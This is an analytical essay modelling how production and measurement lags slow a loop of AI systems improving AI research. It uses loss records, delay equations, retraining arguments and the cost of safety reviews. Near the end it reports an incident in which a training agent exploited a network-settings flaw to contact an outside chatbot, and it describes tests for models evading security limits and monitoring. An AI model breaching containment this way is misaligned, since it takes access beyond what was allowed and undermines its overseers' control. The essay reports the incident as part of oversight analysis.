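If a single change in training caused the faster trend, growth should continue at a new steady rate, and perhaps slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute and can't expand much further. Growth should keep accelerating if the cause was ever better coding agents. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about how long a task AI models can complete, estimated that this length was growing about tenfold a year and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year (own calculation), so growth had neither slowed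 nor accelerated further.

If nostalgebraist is right, the return to research (r) may be higher than it seemed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that anyone who doubts AI's role needs another explanation for the faster progress. Either research effort grew faster for other reasons, such as hiring or more compute for experiments, or the same effort produced more progress than expected. The second possibility would raise r, although a one-time gain from reasoning training is little evidence about whether r would stay high.

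### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The record of perplexity that Pachocki published in November 2026 shows a separate break. The chart uses log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next piece of text (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability of the correct continuation therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47% (own calculation).

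Most of that improvement is recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar scores, and that the steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, fitted two connected lines to the record and found a break in February 2026. Before the break, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After it, loss fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is between four and ten, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site.

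The size of the break is uncertain for other reasons too. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published values may not correct for this. The test set is also small. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute, because plotting them by date doesn't show whether gains came from better methods or larger training runs.

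The break is dated by a model's release, so its cause must have come earlier. Pretraining takes about three months, and post-training and testing have taken roughly two to seven more. On that schedule, the pretraining recipe for a model released in February 2026 would have been fixed between April and September 2025 (own calculation). That was before Anthropic's code output had reached 2.5 times its old level and before most of the growth in agent use at OpenAI. Coding agents are therefore an unlikely cause of the break, though they could have helped with later models on the steeper part of the curve.

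gw's account that OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research in a series of larger runs fits these dates better. gw dates the first new model, code-named Spud, to about March 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra to five or six months later, which left time for one or two more runs of three to four months each. If OpenAI spread its effort evenly over the two years before Spud, the average piece of research took about a year to have an effect (own calculation). An analyst who assumed no lag would attribute the whole gain to work done in 2026, when coding agents were spreading.

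### Why loss and benchmark scores break at different times

Reasoning training explains why OpenAI's benchmark scores rose faster in 2024 while its loss, which leaves out post-training, stayed almost flat. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's benchmark scores but hardly changed its loss. A change in the trend of benchmark scores without a similar change in loss therefore suggests that post-training was the cause.

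In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break at that date. In a December 2026 research note summarized by Techkoll, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Progress in that skill can raise scores while loss barely changes, and slower progress in it could hide the benefit of better pretraining. But if coding agents had sped up all of OpenAI's research at once, loss and capability scores should both have started improving faster, after lags that might differ by a few months.

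Anthropic's loss may also have fallen faster in 2026. METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, and the two companies used different test data. If the change is real, a late expansion of reasoning training can't fully explain it, because such training would hardly affect loss.

### What an internal record removes

A company can measure loss on the day pretraining ends, without waiting for a release or outside testers, and it can include models it never releases. An internal record that dates each model to that day removes the whole measurement lag M. It can even make M slightly negative, because the loss is known before staff have a post-trained model they can use.

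METR's version of OpenAI's record still includes part of M because it plots models by release date. If a model was released seven months after pretraining ended, its gain appears seven months late on the chart. OpenAI could remove this delay by publishing the dates when pretraining ended. Anthropic's internal scores also reduce the delay by including models before their release, but a model still needs at least some post-training before it can be scored on benchmarks.

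Using internal records of model quality does not remove the production lag L. To measure that lag, analysts would need to know when researchers first proposed and tested each method used in the model.

### Agent use and results at OpenAI

OpenAI's reports on its own research show when the use of agents grew, and most of that growth came after the break in loss. The share of research compute going to internal coding by AI rose 100-fold. If it rose at a constant rate, the share in February 2026 was only about 2% of its July level (own calculation). dprkay reads OpenAI's chart as showing that heavy users then doubled their daily spending on AI between July 10 and August 15, to about $7,500 each.

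The number of experiments per active experimenter peaked in August, and in September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. These figures measure activity inside the company and could rise well before any model improves. They may also overstate how independent the agents are. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that OpenAI's success charts leave out uncertain outcomes.

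The capability indexes so far show no break that matches this growth. Agents may add little to progress, or their effect may not yet have reached finished models. Work done in July 2026 should appear in new models by October 2026 if the lag is three months, but not until October 2027 if it is 15 months (own calculation). If OpenAI's scores and loss both begin to improve faster during 2027, without a matching rise in training compute, agents would be a much more plausible cause of that change than they are of the breaks of 2025 and early 2026.

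## What a delay does to a loop of AI improving AI

When AI systems do the research, a production delay slows the growth of research effort, because an improvement can't help find the next one until it is in a working model. With any fixed delay, efficiency can't become infinite in finite time. The same delay slows a loop more if the loop would otherwise run faster.

### The delayed loop

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research effort is proportional to efficiency. Work done at time t − L takes effect at time t, where L is the production lag. The law of progress becomes

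(dA/dt)/A = θ A(t)^(−β) A(t − L)^λ

where θ now includes the size of the chip stock. The difficulty term contains today's efficiency, even though the research took place L years ago. This is correct if researchers can find each idea only once. The methods in use today are all those that researchers had discovered by time t − L, including the ones then waiting for a training run, and those discoveries had already made the next one harder.

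Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, analyze the same equation by working with B = A^β instead of A:

1. B grows β times as fast as A in percentage terms, so dB/dt = βθ B(t) A(t)^(−β) A(t − L)^λ.
2. B(t) and A(t)^(−β) cancel, and A(t − L)^λ equals B(t − L)^r, so dB/dt = βθ B(t − L)^r.

Only past values remain on the right-hand side, so an analyst who knows the history up to year 0 can add up the gains from year 0 to year L, use that result to find the gains from L to 2L, and continue one interval at a time.

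In the earlier example, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so r is 2. Without a delay, the first doubling takes a year and efficiency becomes infinite after 3.4 years. With a delay of six months, and assuming efficiency was constant at 1 before year 0, the original model does all the research for the first six months, and B rises in a straight line from 1 to 1.146. Over the next six months, the improvements from the first six gradually come into use in research, and B reaches 1.315. Since A is B squared, efficiency after a year is 1.73 instead of 2. The table continues from there (own calculation).

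| Year | Efficiency, no delay | Efficiency, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 68 | 8.1 |
| 3.4 | Infinite | 13 |
| 4 | – | 29 |
| 5 | – | 230 |
| 6 | – | 13,000 |

### The threshold stays at r = 1

If r is 1, the gain in B is proportional to B's past value, and B grows at a constant percentage rate. If r is above 1, doubling the past value more than doubles the current gain, and the percentage rate rises. If r is below 1, the percentage rate falls. The length of the delay doesn't change which of these happens.

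Below the threshold, the delay eventually stops mattering. As growth slows, efficiency L years ago gets closer to current efficiency, so A ends up rising roughly as t^(1/(β−λ)) with or without a delay (own calculation).

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also finds, in a more general model, that the delay doesn't affect whether small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. They grow if the reproduction number, a term borrowed from epidemiology, is above 1. This number is the strength of the feedback from AI to research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the law of progress, it is λ/β, which is r (own calculation).

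Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration, and proves that in his model, which has no delay, the conditions that produce one also make efficiency infinite in finite time. With a fixed delay, r above 1 still produces the acceleration, but efficiency no longer becomes infinite in finite time.

### Fast but finite growth above the threshold

A six-month delay keeps efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, because each six-month interval depends only on the one before it. Research effort between year 1 and year 1.5 depends on efficiency between year 0.5 and year 1, which is finite. The gains over those six months therefore add up to a finite number, and the same argument applies to every later interval.

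Growth still becomes extremely fast. Once B rises many times over within each delay, nearly all of its value comes from the latest interval, so B(t) is roughly a constant times B(t − L)^r. Log B is then about r times what it was one delay earlier, and so is log A. Li and colleagues prove that this is the long-run rate. Log A doubles every ln 2 / ln r delays, which is 3.8 delays when r is 1.2, or 1.9 years if each delay is six months. If efficiency had already risen a thousandfold, it would rise another thousandfold in the next 1.9 years, and a millionfold in the 1.9 years after that.

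The loop can take a long time to reach this rate. In the example with r = 2, log A should eventually double over each delay period, but in the last six months of the table it grows only by a factor of 1.34 (own calculation).

Li and colleagues give an example in which r is 1.386 and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. Without a delay, efficiency becomes infinite after 16.7 months. With a three-month delay, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. They also prove that a fixed delay keeps efficiency finite when discoveries arrive at random times, but they leave open whether growth then settles at the same long-run rate.

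Burtsev derives a similar limit on how quickly a small lead grows. If a discovery puts a developer slightly ahead of its expected path, the lead grows at a rate of at most ln r / L, however fast the research is. For r = 1.2 and a six-month delay, the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. At a more ordinary pace, with efficiency growing by 1.0 log points a year and β = 0.5, doubling takes about nine years, compared with seven without a delay (own calculation). A loop that has just crossed the threshold would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth.

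Neither limit prevents a large gain within a single delay. In the table's example, efficiency rises 11-fold between year 5.5 and year 6 (own calculation). In Burtsev's fastest scenario, which has a six-month delay, AI goes from an illustrative threshold for human-level AI to one for superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than the delay itself. Without feedback, this takes 72 years. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate the model's behavior, not to forecast.

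*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gets the same result from a model in which each generation of AI builds the next. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can be completed before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord concludes that we should by default expect growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, although such growth is a curiosity in the usual models.

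### A fixed delay costs more in a faster loop

The threshold case, r = 1, has an exact solution:

1. If efficiency grows at a constant rate g, then A(t − L) = A(t) e^(−gL).
2. Since λ equals β, the powers of A(t) cancel when this goes into the delayed law, leaving g = θ e^(−λgL).

Without a delay, g would equal θ. A delay puts g on both sides of the equation, so the delay's effect depends on how fast the loop is going. The next table gives the solutions for λ = 0.5, with growth in log points a year (own calculation).

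| Growth without a delay | Three-month delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

A six-month delay cuts the growth rate of the slowest loop by 18% and that of a loop that would otherwise grow by 10 log points a year by 62%. The AI systems doing the research are only slightly behind the latest methods in the slowest loop, where efficiency rises 1.5-fold in six months, but they are far behind in the faster loop, where it rises almost sevenfold. The delay reduces the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to 2.3-fold in the slowest loop and from 22,000-fold to 46-fold in the faster one.

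### Why only the production lag counts

The measurement lag M doesn't appear in any of these equations, because a developer can use a new model for research before outsiders have seen it.

This makes past data less useful for forecasting, since they show only the sum L + M. If the sum is 12 months, the production lag could be three months or nine. Suppose a loop would grow by 10 log points a year without a delay. At r = 1, it grows by 5.2 log points a year (a 180-fold gain) with the shorter production lag and by 3.1 (a 22-fold gain) with the longer one. At r = 1.2, log A eventually doubles every 11 months with the shorter lag and every 34 months with the longer one (own calculation).

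### The shape of the lag distribution

Real methods take different amounts of time to pay off, so research effort should depend on a weighted average of past efficiency. If any fixed share p of research pays off immediately, the loop again reaches infinity in finite time for r above 1. Effective research effort is then at least p times what it would be with no delay, so the loop grows at least as fast as an undelayed loop with θ multiplied by p^λ, which still reaches infinity, but later. In the example with r = 2, a share of 25% would make the loop reach infinity within about 14 years, however long the rest of the research took to pay off (own calculation). Li and colleagues warn that their result doesn't cover a loop with an extra channel of this kind.

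The share of research that takes effect immediately doesn't have to be a separate lump. *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations* (Appleby and Patterson, 2017) studies equations in which growth depends on a weighted sum over the past, and the delayed loop has this form when λ is 1. The paper shows that, for r above 1, the solution reaches infinity in finite time for any continuous set of weights that is positive at zero delay. Geometric weights, which are highest at the start, meet this condition, and for them the result also holds for other values of λ (own calculation). An older theorem by Brunner and Yang, which the paper cites, also covers gamma curves, which can start at zero and rise at once. It therefore takes a minimum delay, a period in which no research at all has taken effect, to rule out reaching infinity in finite time.

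The lognormal prior built earlier from nine dated methods has no minimum delay, so in theory it also allows growth to reach infinity. But it puts only about 0.03% of the effect in the first month (own calculation). Whether growth can reach infinity depends entirely on that early share, and the nine methods provide almost no information about it.

It also depends on the fast improvements never running out. Ord points out that some loops are already very short, such as an agent that rewrites the software it operates through. He expects these loops to run out of gains quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The share of research that yields immediate gains would then fall toward zero, and the slower parts of the process would again determine the speed of progress.

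The distribution of lags affects the speed of growth even when growth can't become infinite in finite time. The next table compares three lag distributions at r = 1, all with a mean of six months and λ = 0.5 (own calculation).

| Lag distribution | Growth if θ is 1.0 | Growth if θ is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every method takes six months | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| Geometric weights | 0.84 | 5.3 |
| Half at once, half after a year | 0.85 | 7.1 |

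The results differ by 4% at the slower pace, which no existing dataset could detect, and almost twofold at the faster pace, because a fast loop depends mostly on the improvements that arrive early. A fixed delay gives the slowest growth of any distribution with the same mean, so a forecaster who treats the average lag as a fixed delay will underestimate the speed of the loop.

### Delays that shrink

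Progress can also become infinite in a finite time if each delay is a fixed fraction of the last. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many generations fit into five years. Ord shows that the delays have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Generations that take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on don't shrink quickly enough, because their sum is infinite. Infinite progress in a finite time is also impossible if the delays stop shrinking at some minimum, even one minute.

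In Ord's model, an infinite series of generations is enough to reach infinity, even if each generation adds only a fixed amount. The law of progress sets a stricter condition, because a shorter generation also leaves less time for research. At r = 1, growth can never exceed θ, so efficiency is still finite after five years. Reaching infinity therefore still requires r above 1 (own calculation).

Forethought tested a version of its August 2025 simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Developers achieve this by using part of their software gains to speed up training instead of improving models. The chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year was 57% in this version and 56% in the comparison run without retraining.

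That result depends heavily on the assumed rule. If a delay shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, efficiency rises by about the same factor during every delay. A(t − L) is then a constant fraction of A(t), and the loop behaves like one with no delay and a smaller θ (own calculation). Training time can never become the main bottleneck under this rule, but it could if training runs had a minimum length.

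### How a fitted constant hides the delay

A forecaster usually estimates θ from past growth and then lets AI supply the research effort. As shown earlier, a forecaster who ignores the delay gets a θ that is e^(−λ g_I L) times the true value, where g_I is the steady growth rate of past effort. This smaller θ makes up for the missing delay only in a loop that grows as fast as past effort did. At r = 1, the error in the forecast is

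projected growth / actual growth = e^(λL(g − g_I))

where g is the loop's actual growth rate. If the loop is faster than past effort growth, the forecast is too high, and if it is slower, the forecast is too low. The table assumes λ = 0.5 and past effort growth of 0.86 log points a year, Tadepalli's figure for staff at leading AI companies (own calculation).

| Projected growth, no delay in the model | Actual growth, six-month delay | Actual growth, one-year delay |
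|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

No test on the historical data would reveal the problem, because the forecast is exact at the old pace. The mistake is more serious for r above 1, because the fitted model predicts that the loop will reach infinity by a particular date, while a loop with a fixed delay never reaches it.

The corrected θ and the delay have to go into the model together, because correcting θ alone would make the forecast worse. With a six-month delay, the true θ is 24% larger than the fitted one, so a forecaster who raised θ but left the delay out of the model would project growth of 12.4 instead of 10.

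Forethought's main simulation has no explicit delay, and its constants are set to match the pace of progress that Forethought assumes when AI fully automates AI research. Forethought assumes that software, measured by the amount of research labour it can supply, has recently doubled every three months, and its median estimate is that full automation makes progress eight times faster. Software would then double every 11 days, and a three-month production lag would span eight doublings. Forethought says that its estimate of the initial speed already allows for training time. Leaving out an explicit delay would therefore distort the results only later, as the pace of progress changed.

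### What the equations leave out

The delayed loop assumes that AI can do every research task. If AI still has to take over tasks from humans, as in Tadepalli's model, delays should slow that process too, because a new ability can't help until a working AI model has it. Tadepalli's model doesn't include such delays.

Cunningham and colleagues list data and compute for running AI researchers, as well as compute for experiments, as inputs that could run short. If experiments are a strong complement to AI labour, λ falls as the loop speeds up. The equations also treat the developer as isolated. Burtsev shows that several companies can together pass the threshold by adopting one another's methods, even if none would pass it alone.

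Burtsev also models an upper limit by making progress harder as AI approaches that limit, which eventually pushes the reproduction number below 1. Forethought guesses that the limit is between 10^6 and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research. With such a limit, in practice, a fixed delay postpones the outcome. In the example with r = 2, efficiency rises a millionfold in about 3.4 years without a delay and in about 6.5 years with a six-month delay (own calculation).

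## Which delays automation can shorten

The production lag, L, is a single number in these equations, but it combines several kinds of delay. AI systems that write code and analyze results shorten some of them. Waiting for chips, an earlier result or someone's approval takes as long as before unless something else changes too.

### Four causes of delay

The imaginary method in the first section took twelve months to go from an idea to a model the company's staff could use. The table sorts those months by cause. The split between researcher time and compute is a guess (own calculation).

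| Cause | Steps | Months | Months if researchers work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Writing and debugging code, analyzing results | 3 | 0.3 |
| Compute | Small experiments and scaling tests | 2 | 2 |
| Sequence | Waiting for the next training run, then the run itself | 6 | 6 |
| Decisions | Final tests and approval for internal use | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 12 | 9.3 |

Researchers working ten times as fast would shorten the delay by only 22%, and infinitely fast researchers would shorten it by 25%. They could still speed up progress a great deal, because they would have many more methods ready for each training run. In the law of progress, this kind of automation raises research effort, I, but barely changes L.

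### Researcher time

The evidence that AI saves researchers time is strongest for routine work. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. Agents are also good at fixing problems with research software, which used to delay experiments. Several teams that held office hours for stuck researchers saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

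Automation helps with some tasks more than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A new method that needs that kind of code is still delayed until a human engineer writes it.

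OpenAI reports that high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Compute for experiments

Scarce compute limits how many experiments a company can run at once and lengthens the wait for each large one. More AI researchers don't add chips, but they may need fewer experiments to learn the same thing. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily labor can replace compute. If σ is above 1, extra labor can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

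Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The estimate of σ, based on 27 yearly observations, was 2.58.

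The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw compute. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages because frontier models had grown so much. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

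Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. That assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments of a given size. But if it uses the same algorithms to train better frontier models, its experiments may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu point out that, in that case, efficiency gains don't change the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run.

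Forethought's March 2025 paper on automated AI research gives reasons to expect small tests to be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run, a test of that size took less than a day. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments, and stop each one as soon as it has given its result.

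These savings depend on the method, since some of the most valuable methods save little compute in small runs. Skills that appear only in large models also have to be tested on large models.

Researchers' guesses suggest that compute is a moderate bottleneck. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario about automated AI research. According to Forethought, its team asked researchers how they would do with a tenth of their compute, and the researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly. If research speed follows a power law in compute, 1% less compute slows research by about 0.22% (own calculation). These are opinions about a situation that the researchers may never have faced.

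### The retraining argument

Even a company with plenty of compute has to do some things in order. The best-known objection to a very fast software feedback loop concerns training runs:

1. AI researchers find a better training method.
2. The method can't make those AI researchers any better until the company has trained a new model with it.
3. Training a frontier model from scratch takes about three months.
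4. The loop can therefore complete at most four generations a year, however fast the AI researchers think.
5. If each generation can improve on the last by only a limited amount, yearly progress is limited too.

The argument depends on the fifth step because growth can still become extremely fast with a fixed delay if there is no limit on the gain per generation, as the delay equation showed. But if each generation is at most three times as good as the last, four generations a year give at most an 81-fold gain per year (own calculation).

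Forethought replies that a company could improve its AI researchers without a long training run. It could write better prompts, build better tools around the model, train an existing model a little further, or find ways to modify parts of it. A long wait for new models would give researchers a strong reason to look for such methods. It is unclear how far these improvements can go before the underlying model limits them, and Forethought acknowledges that these methods may not work or may run out.

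The other reply is that training runs can get shorter. If new methods make training 30 times as efficient, the company could use the whole gain to train a better model, or it could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 25% shorter than the one before, the runs will take less than eight months in total, however many there are.

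Gains used to shorten a training run can't also improve the next generation of AI researchers, so r has to stay above 1 after those gains are subtracted. Forethought concedes that this may be impossible.

There is little sign yet that AI is shortening the training runs themselves. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. That would save less than a day on a three-month run (own calculation). According to gw's account of OpenAI in 2026, the company's runs still took three to four months each, even as research sped up.

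### How much retraining slows the loop

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) gives two estimates by Davidson of the slowdown from retraining, the first based on how many times software has to double. Davidson's rough median is that software has to double five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a much more explosive case, the number of doublings needed rises from one to two.

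The count is slightly too optimistic, because the sixth doubling also uses up some of the easier ideas. If doubling the supply of AI labor raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.3, the median in Forethought's later simulation, the total is 6.5 instead of six (own calculation). The count also assumes a shorter run can still use all the company's chips efficiently. Davidson warns that if it can't, retraining could slow the loop much more.

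The second estimate comes from a simulation that begins when AI has just automated AI research. At that point software is doubling every month, about ten times as fast as Davidson's estimate of the pace in early 2025. The company then trains its model continuously. The table gives the months until capabilities become infinite in the simulation. Davidson treats infinite capabilities as a stand-in for some other limit.

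| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. Davidson concludes that with three-month runs, the process is unlikely to finish in under ten months.

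Some of this slowdown may come from having less compute for research rather than from waiting. The version with retraining spends half its compute on training, while the other version spends all of it on research. If progress is proportional to research compute, this doubles the time (own calculation), which is as large as the whole effect of the 30-day run. But the simulation also understates the delay in one respect, because its model keeps everything it has learned and improves every day. It never starts from scratch, so the loop has no minimum delay.

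Davidson's two estimates differ because they assume different histories. The simulation starts with a long training run and a sudden jump in the pace of research. The count of doublings assumes that automation arrives gradually and that companies have been shortening their training runs all along. Automation has been gradual so far, but gw's account suggests that training runs haven't gotten shorter.

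Davidson also wrote in 2025 that new frontier models came out every one to two years, so a three-month run took up only a small part of the cycle. By gw's dates, OpenAI's Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart. If that interval becomes normal, a training run takes up more than half of it, and a company can't speed up the cycle much further without shortening the run.

### A four-month run that shrinks

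A company that uses efficiency gains to shorten its training runs gives up some growth in effective compute. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed, the first run takes four months, and each generation of AI researchers doubles training efficiency in time for the next run. Effective compute is then the length of a run multiplied by its efficiency. The company could train its second model for four months on twice the effective compute of the first, or for two months on the same amount.

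Davidson's median suggests using one doubling in six to shorten training runs. Each run is then 11% shorter than the last, and each model gets 1.78 times as much effective compute as the previous one, instead of twice as much (own calculation).

| Generation | Length of run, months | Month in which the run ends | Effective compute, first run = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 5.7 |
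| 7 | 2.0 | 20.3 | 32 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 28.5 | 1,000 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 32.6 | 33,000 |

At this rate, infinitely many runs would fit into 37 months. Most of that time would go to the first few generations, which are barely shortened. By generation 19, the AI researchers would have to double efficiency every two weeks instead of every four months. If they couldn't keep up, the shorter runs would bring smaller gains, and the company would do better to train for longer.

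### Delays in published projections

Forethought's August 2025 simulation has no fixed lag. The version with retraining, which follows the same rule as Davidson's count, gave almost the same results as the version without it. Even for a gain of at least ten years of AI progress in a single year, the chance was 19% with retraining and 17% without.

Retraining matters so little there mainly because the typical simulated loop barely accelerates. At the median values, software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled, so one extra doubling makes little difference. Returns also fall as software approaches its limits, and at the median they drop below 1 after about six doublings (own calculation). From then on, the retraining rule makes progress slow less quickly, because the company can let its training runs grow longer again. That may be why the chance of a large gain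 is slightly higher with retraining.

The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand new models, make them safe or assess legal risks. Its results are therefore forecasts for a company that never deliberately delays its work.

According to Forethought, the forecast in *AI 2027* depends less on estimates of r than on how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without help from AI. Forethought's rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of progress faster than the *AI 2027* median.

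An estimate of human research time already includes the time for training runs, so a forecaster has to decide whether AI speeds those up as well. Suppose a project would take people 36 months, including six for training runs, and AI makes research 20 times as fast. Applying that multiplier to the whole project assumes that training runs speed up equally, and gives 1.8 months. If the training runs stay the same length, the project takes 7.5 months (own calculation).

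Among these projections, only Davidson's simulation of continuous retraining lets a reader vary the initial training time, at 30 or 100 days. The models by Li and colleagues and by Burtsev keep the delay fixed however fast research becomes, so the delay eventually determines how fast the loop runs.

### Reviews as a chosen delay

The delay from a safety review lasts as long as the company or a government wants it to, because a company could skip the review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages in a model's life: research in isolated environments, use by staff, and release to outsiders. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

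Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security limits and how easily people can monitor it. One test replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. These tests can lengthen the production lag, while the review before public release lengthens only the measurement lag. The tests may not completely stop the feedback loop, because researchers can already use the model in an isolated environment, where OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

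OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This requirement would interrupt the run, which is already the longest step.

An incident on September 20 shows that AI can speed up the detection of a problem more than its investigation and repair. An agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, eleven days after the incident, while it investigated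 the cause and added two independent barriers.

Safety concerns had already delayed larger projects. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, 日本時事新聞 reports. Delaying a run of that size also delays every method that depended on it.

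In a personal proposal titled *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a law set a minimum period of safety testing before a company can use a new model internally. The minimum would initially be 10 days and could rise to 90. The period would begin when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and the developer could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking further training, partly because methods would then accumulate during the delay and all take effect later.

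annawang also mentions a stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which would let only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier do or assist AI research. The cost of such rules depends on the speed of the loop. Take the earlier case of r = 1 and λ = 0.5, with an existing production lag of three months. In a slow loop, which would grow by 1.0 log points a year without any delay, an added wait of 10 days cuts the growth rate by 1%, 90 days by 9% and nine months by 21%. In a fast loop, which would grow by 10, the cuts are 4%, 26% and 49% (own calculation).

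A rule that seems to slow progress only a little today would therefore slow it much more if AI research sped up sharply, which is when the rule's supporters most want progress slowed. A company that followed the rule while its competitors did not would also be at a greater disadvantage.

Automation may make reviews longer. AI can run more tests in a day, but annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as those that arise when many agents work together or one agent works on a long task. Watching an agent through a month of work could take close to a month, however fast the evaluator is.

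A fixed-length review also changes the example of the four-month run. If every new model needs a month of review before it can do research, the company completes ten generations in the 37 months that would otherwise allow infinitely many. The review takes up a fifth of the first cycle and half of the thirteenth (own calculation). The older AI researchers would keep working during each review, so later models would improve by more than the example assumes, but each generation would still take at least a month.
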